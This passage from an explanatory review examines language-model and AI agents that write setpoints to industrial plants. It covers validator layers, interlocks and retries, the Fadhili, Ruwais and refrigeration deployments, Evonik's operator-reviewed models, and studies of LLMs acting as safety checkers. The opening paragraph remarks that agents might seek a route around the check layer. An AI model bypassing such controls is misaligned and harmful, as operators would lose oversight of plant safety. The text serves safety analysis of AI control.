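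Operators can also change setpoints on the PLC through the plant's supervisory control software, and one of the past incidents in the replay tests was a series of setpoint changes from outside the agent's server. A check on the server would not detect such a write. During the 14 runs, setpoints changed only through the layer, so the agents either didn't look for another route or didn't find one. The study is good evidence for putting checks outside the language model, but it doesn't test a limit inside the controller.

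In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language-model agent operates a real sputtering machine, which builds up mirrors from thin layers of material. The machine's existing control application checks every write, so the agent contains no safety logic. The team has not tested this arrangement against deliberate attempts to break it. Several important rules, including those for the power supply's ramp rate and the coating's thickness, are project policies that the machine doesn't enforce.

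*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) reports that a language model changed values on a spray-coating machine built by Hofmann and colleagues. The model wrote over OPC UA with no safety check between it and the controller, although Hofmann's team noted that one could be added.

### Fadhili, Ruwais and a french-fry producer

The best-known industrial systems that write to a plant are not described as language models, and their makers publish much less about them than Joo and Kim did.

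At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, AI agents control the unit that removes acid gases, such as hydrogen sulfide, from natural gas. The unit absorbs these gases in an amine solution, then drives them out with steam so it can reuse the amine. Yokogawa (2025) trained the agents on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score. It then introduced them in three phases, one part of the unit at a time. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the simulator tests covered the agents' behavior near operating limits, and the plant's interlocks stayed in place.

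The interlocks are reassuring but act late. On the example reactor, they would be like the trip at 195 °C, and an engineer would also want to know what keeps the agent below 180 °C. Yokogawa says the agents control the unit "directly", which could mean that they write setpoints to existing loops or move valves themselves. If they move valves, setpoint limits don't constrain them.

Honeywell piloted an AI agent at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais to handle abnormal situations. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article written for Honeywell, reports that the agent found and corrected them with minimal operator oversight. This is riskier than saving energy because the agent acts when the plant is already behaving unusually, and limits chosen for steady running may no longer fit. Ford argues that companies need explicit rules for what an AI may recommend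 and what it may carry out, but he doesn't give the rules that applied at Ruwais.

The refrigeration system belongs to a large producer of frozen french fries. The engineering company Actemium built an optimizer called RtCOP, short for "Real-Time Coefficient of Performance". The coefficient of performance is the amount of cooling per unit of electricity. Rockwell Automation (2026) calls RtCOP an autonomous AI application but doesn't explain the method, which might be a fairly conventional ranking of machines by efficiency.

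| | Fadhili gas plant | Borouge, Ruwais | French-fry refrigeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software may write | Not published in detail | Not given | Which combination of compressors, condensers and evaporators to use |
| What bounds it | The existing safety functions of the control system, with no numerical limits published | Not given | Not given |
| Claimed gain | 10 to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, fewer manual interventions | No figure | 17% better energy efficiency, about $130,000 a year per site |
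| Who claims it | Yokogawa, as initial results still under evaluation | None to attribute | Rockwell Automation, whose control system runs the optimizer |

RtCOP's writes don't fit neatly into the setpoint level because it chooses which compressors run. High and low limits can't bound these on-off decisions, so engineers would need other rules, such as a minimum amount of available cooling and a minimum rest between starts of the same motor. RtCOP also runs on the plant's DCS, which makes it less dependent on an outside server. But if its limits are in the same program, a new version of the optimizer could change them too.

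The savings are plausible, but outsiders can't check them. If 17% better efficiency means 17% more cooling from the same electricity, the electricity needed for a given amount of cooling falls by 14.5%, and a saving of $130,000 implies a refrigeration bill of about $900,000 a year. If it means 17% less electricity for the same cooling, the implied bill is about $765,000. None of the three accounts includes the number of rejected writes or operator takeovers, which would be more useful than the energy savings to an engineer deciding how much authority to grant.

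### Evonik's models, with operators in between

Plants can get some of the gain without giving AI write access. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik Oxeno, a business of the German chemical company Evonik, now uses AI-based process models at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Engineers built the models from more than a million precomputed simulations, so the models can recommend operating conditions within seconds. Operators review each recommendation before adjusting the plant.

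In a 1-butene distillation process, average daily steam use was 6% lower after operators got a dashboard based on these models in late 2024, and the product stayed within specification. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the difference. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 10 to 15% at Fadhili, because the processes are different.

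The case for write authority depends on how much more a plant saves when the software acts by itself than when an operator acts on the same advice. None of these companies has published that difference. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the models' results to its control systems. It could then measure the difference, perhaps by alternating weeks of automatic and operator-reviewed changes on the same distillation column. If the difference were small, there would be little reason to accept the extra risk.

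### Simulated plants with a validator

Researchers can let a language model fail any number of times in simulation. Several studies put a validator between the model and the simulated plant and let the model retry after each rejection.

Vyas and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on the simulated reactor described earlier and on a set of four mixing tanks, injecting faults such as a clogged pipe or a worn pump. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) asked models to solve an abstract version of the same problem by finding a permitted route from a faulty plant state back to normal operation. In both studies, the models had up to five retries.

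| Test | Model | Runs | Failed despite retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, three kinds of fault | GPT-4.1-mini | 30 | 2 |
| Reactor, three kinds of fault | GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 7 |
| Mixing tanks, five kinds of fault | GPT-4.1-mini | 50 | 0 |
| Mixing tanks, five kinds of fault | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 9 |
| Route through 25 plant states | GPT-4o | 20 | 0 |
| Route through 25 plant states | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 20 | 14 |

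On the reactor, for example, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed when the model used up its retries and a fixed fallback policy took over, even if the plant kept operating. The failure rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often the plant would have needed its fallback than of how often it would have had an accident. For GPT-4o-mini on the reactor, the rate was almost one run in four, so a plant that relied on such a system would need a fallback as well tested as the copilot. Newer models may do much better.

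Retries helped most when the mistake was a slip. GPT-4o chose a forbidden route on its first attempt in 4 of the 20 hardest cases and corrected all four. Llama got 15 wrong and corrected only one, mostly because it proposed routes it had already tried, despite instructions to avoid them.

On the mixing tanks, GPT-4o-mini switched on every pump and valve that the recovery needed. But when the main pump was worn, it kept starting that pump as well, so 71 of the 184 devices it switched on should have stayed off. A list of permitted actions for each recovery route would have blocked those commands without a simulation.

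Vyas and Mercangöz also tried direct control of a small laboratory device with two heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. Here, language-model agents validated the actions with the help of a checking tool. If no action passed after a fixed number of attempts, the software applied the best one available, so this kind of check can improve or delay a bad command but can't block it.

GPT-3.5's average temperature error was 35% larger than an ordinary PID controller's on the physical heaters and about three times as large in simulation. Each decision on the real device took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. The heaters kept running at the old power in the meantime, so the model's readings were out of date by the time it decided. The simulation avoided this by pausing the heaters while the model decided. A real plant can't pause, so the final check on a copilot's write should use measurements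 taken at the moment of writing.

Taukoor and colleagues tested whether language models can serve as the check. They wrote 15 pairs of cases in which the same command is safe in one plant state and unsafe in another. For example, a tank heater may be switched on when the tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. Four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters had to allow or deny each command. Without the plant's current state, none could reliably tell the paired cases apart, even with the rules. With both the rules and the state, the best model got both answers right in 13 of the 15 pairs, and the worst in none.

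Accuracy figures hid some of these failures. One model, given only the command text, denied everything and still scored 66% because about two-thirds of the test cases were unsafe. On a plant, a checker like that would block every useful write, and operators would soon switch it off. An ordinary program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right, but the same rules defined the correct answers, so this tested the inputs more than the program. Larger language models might also get all 15 right, but there is little reason to use one for a rule as simple as the heater's.
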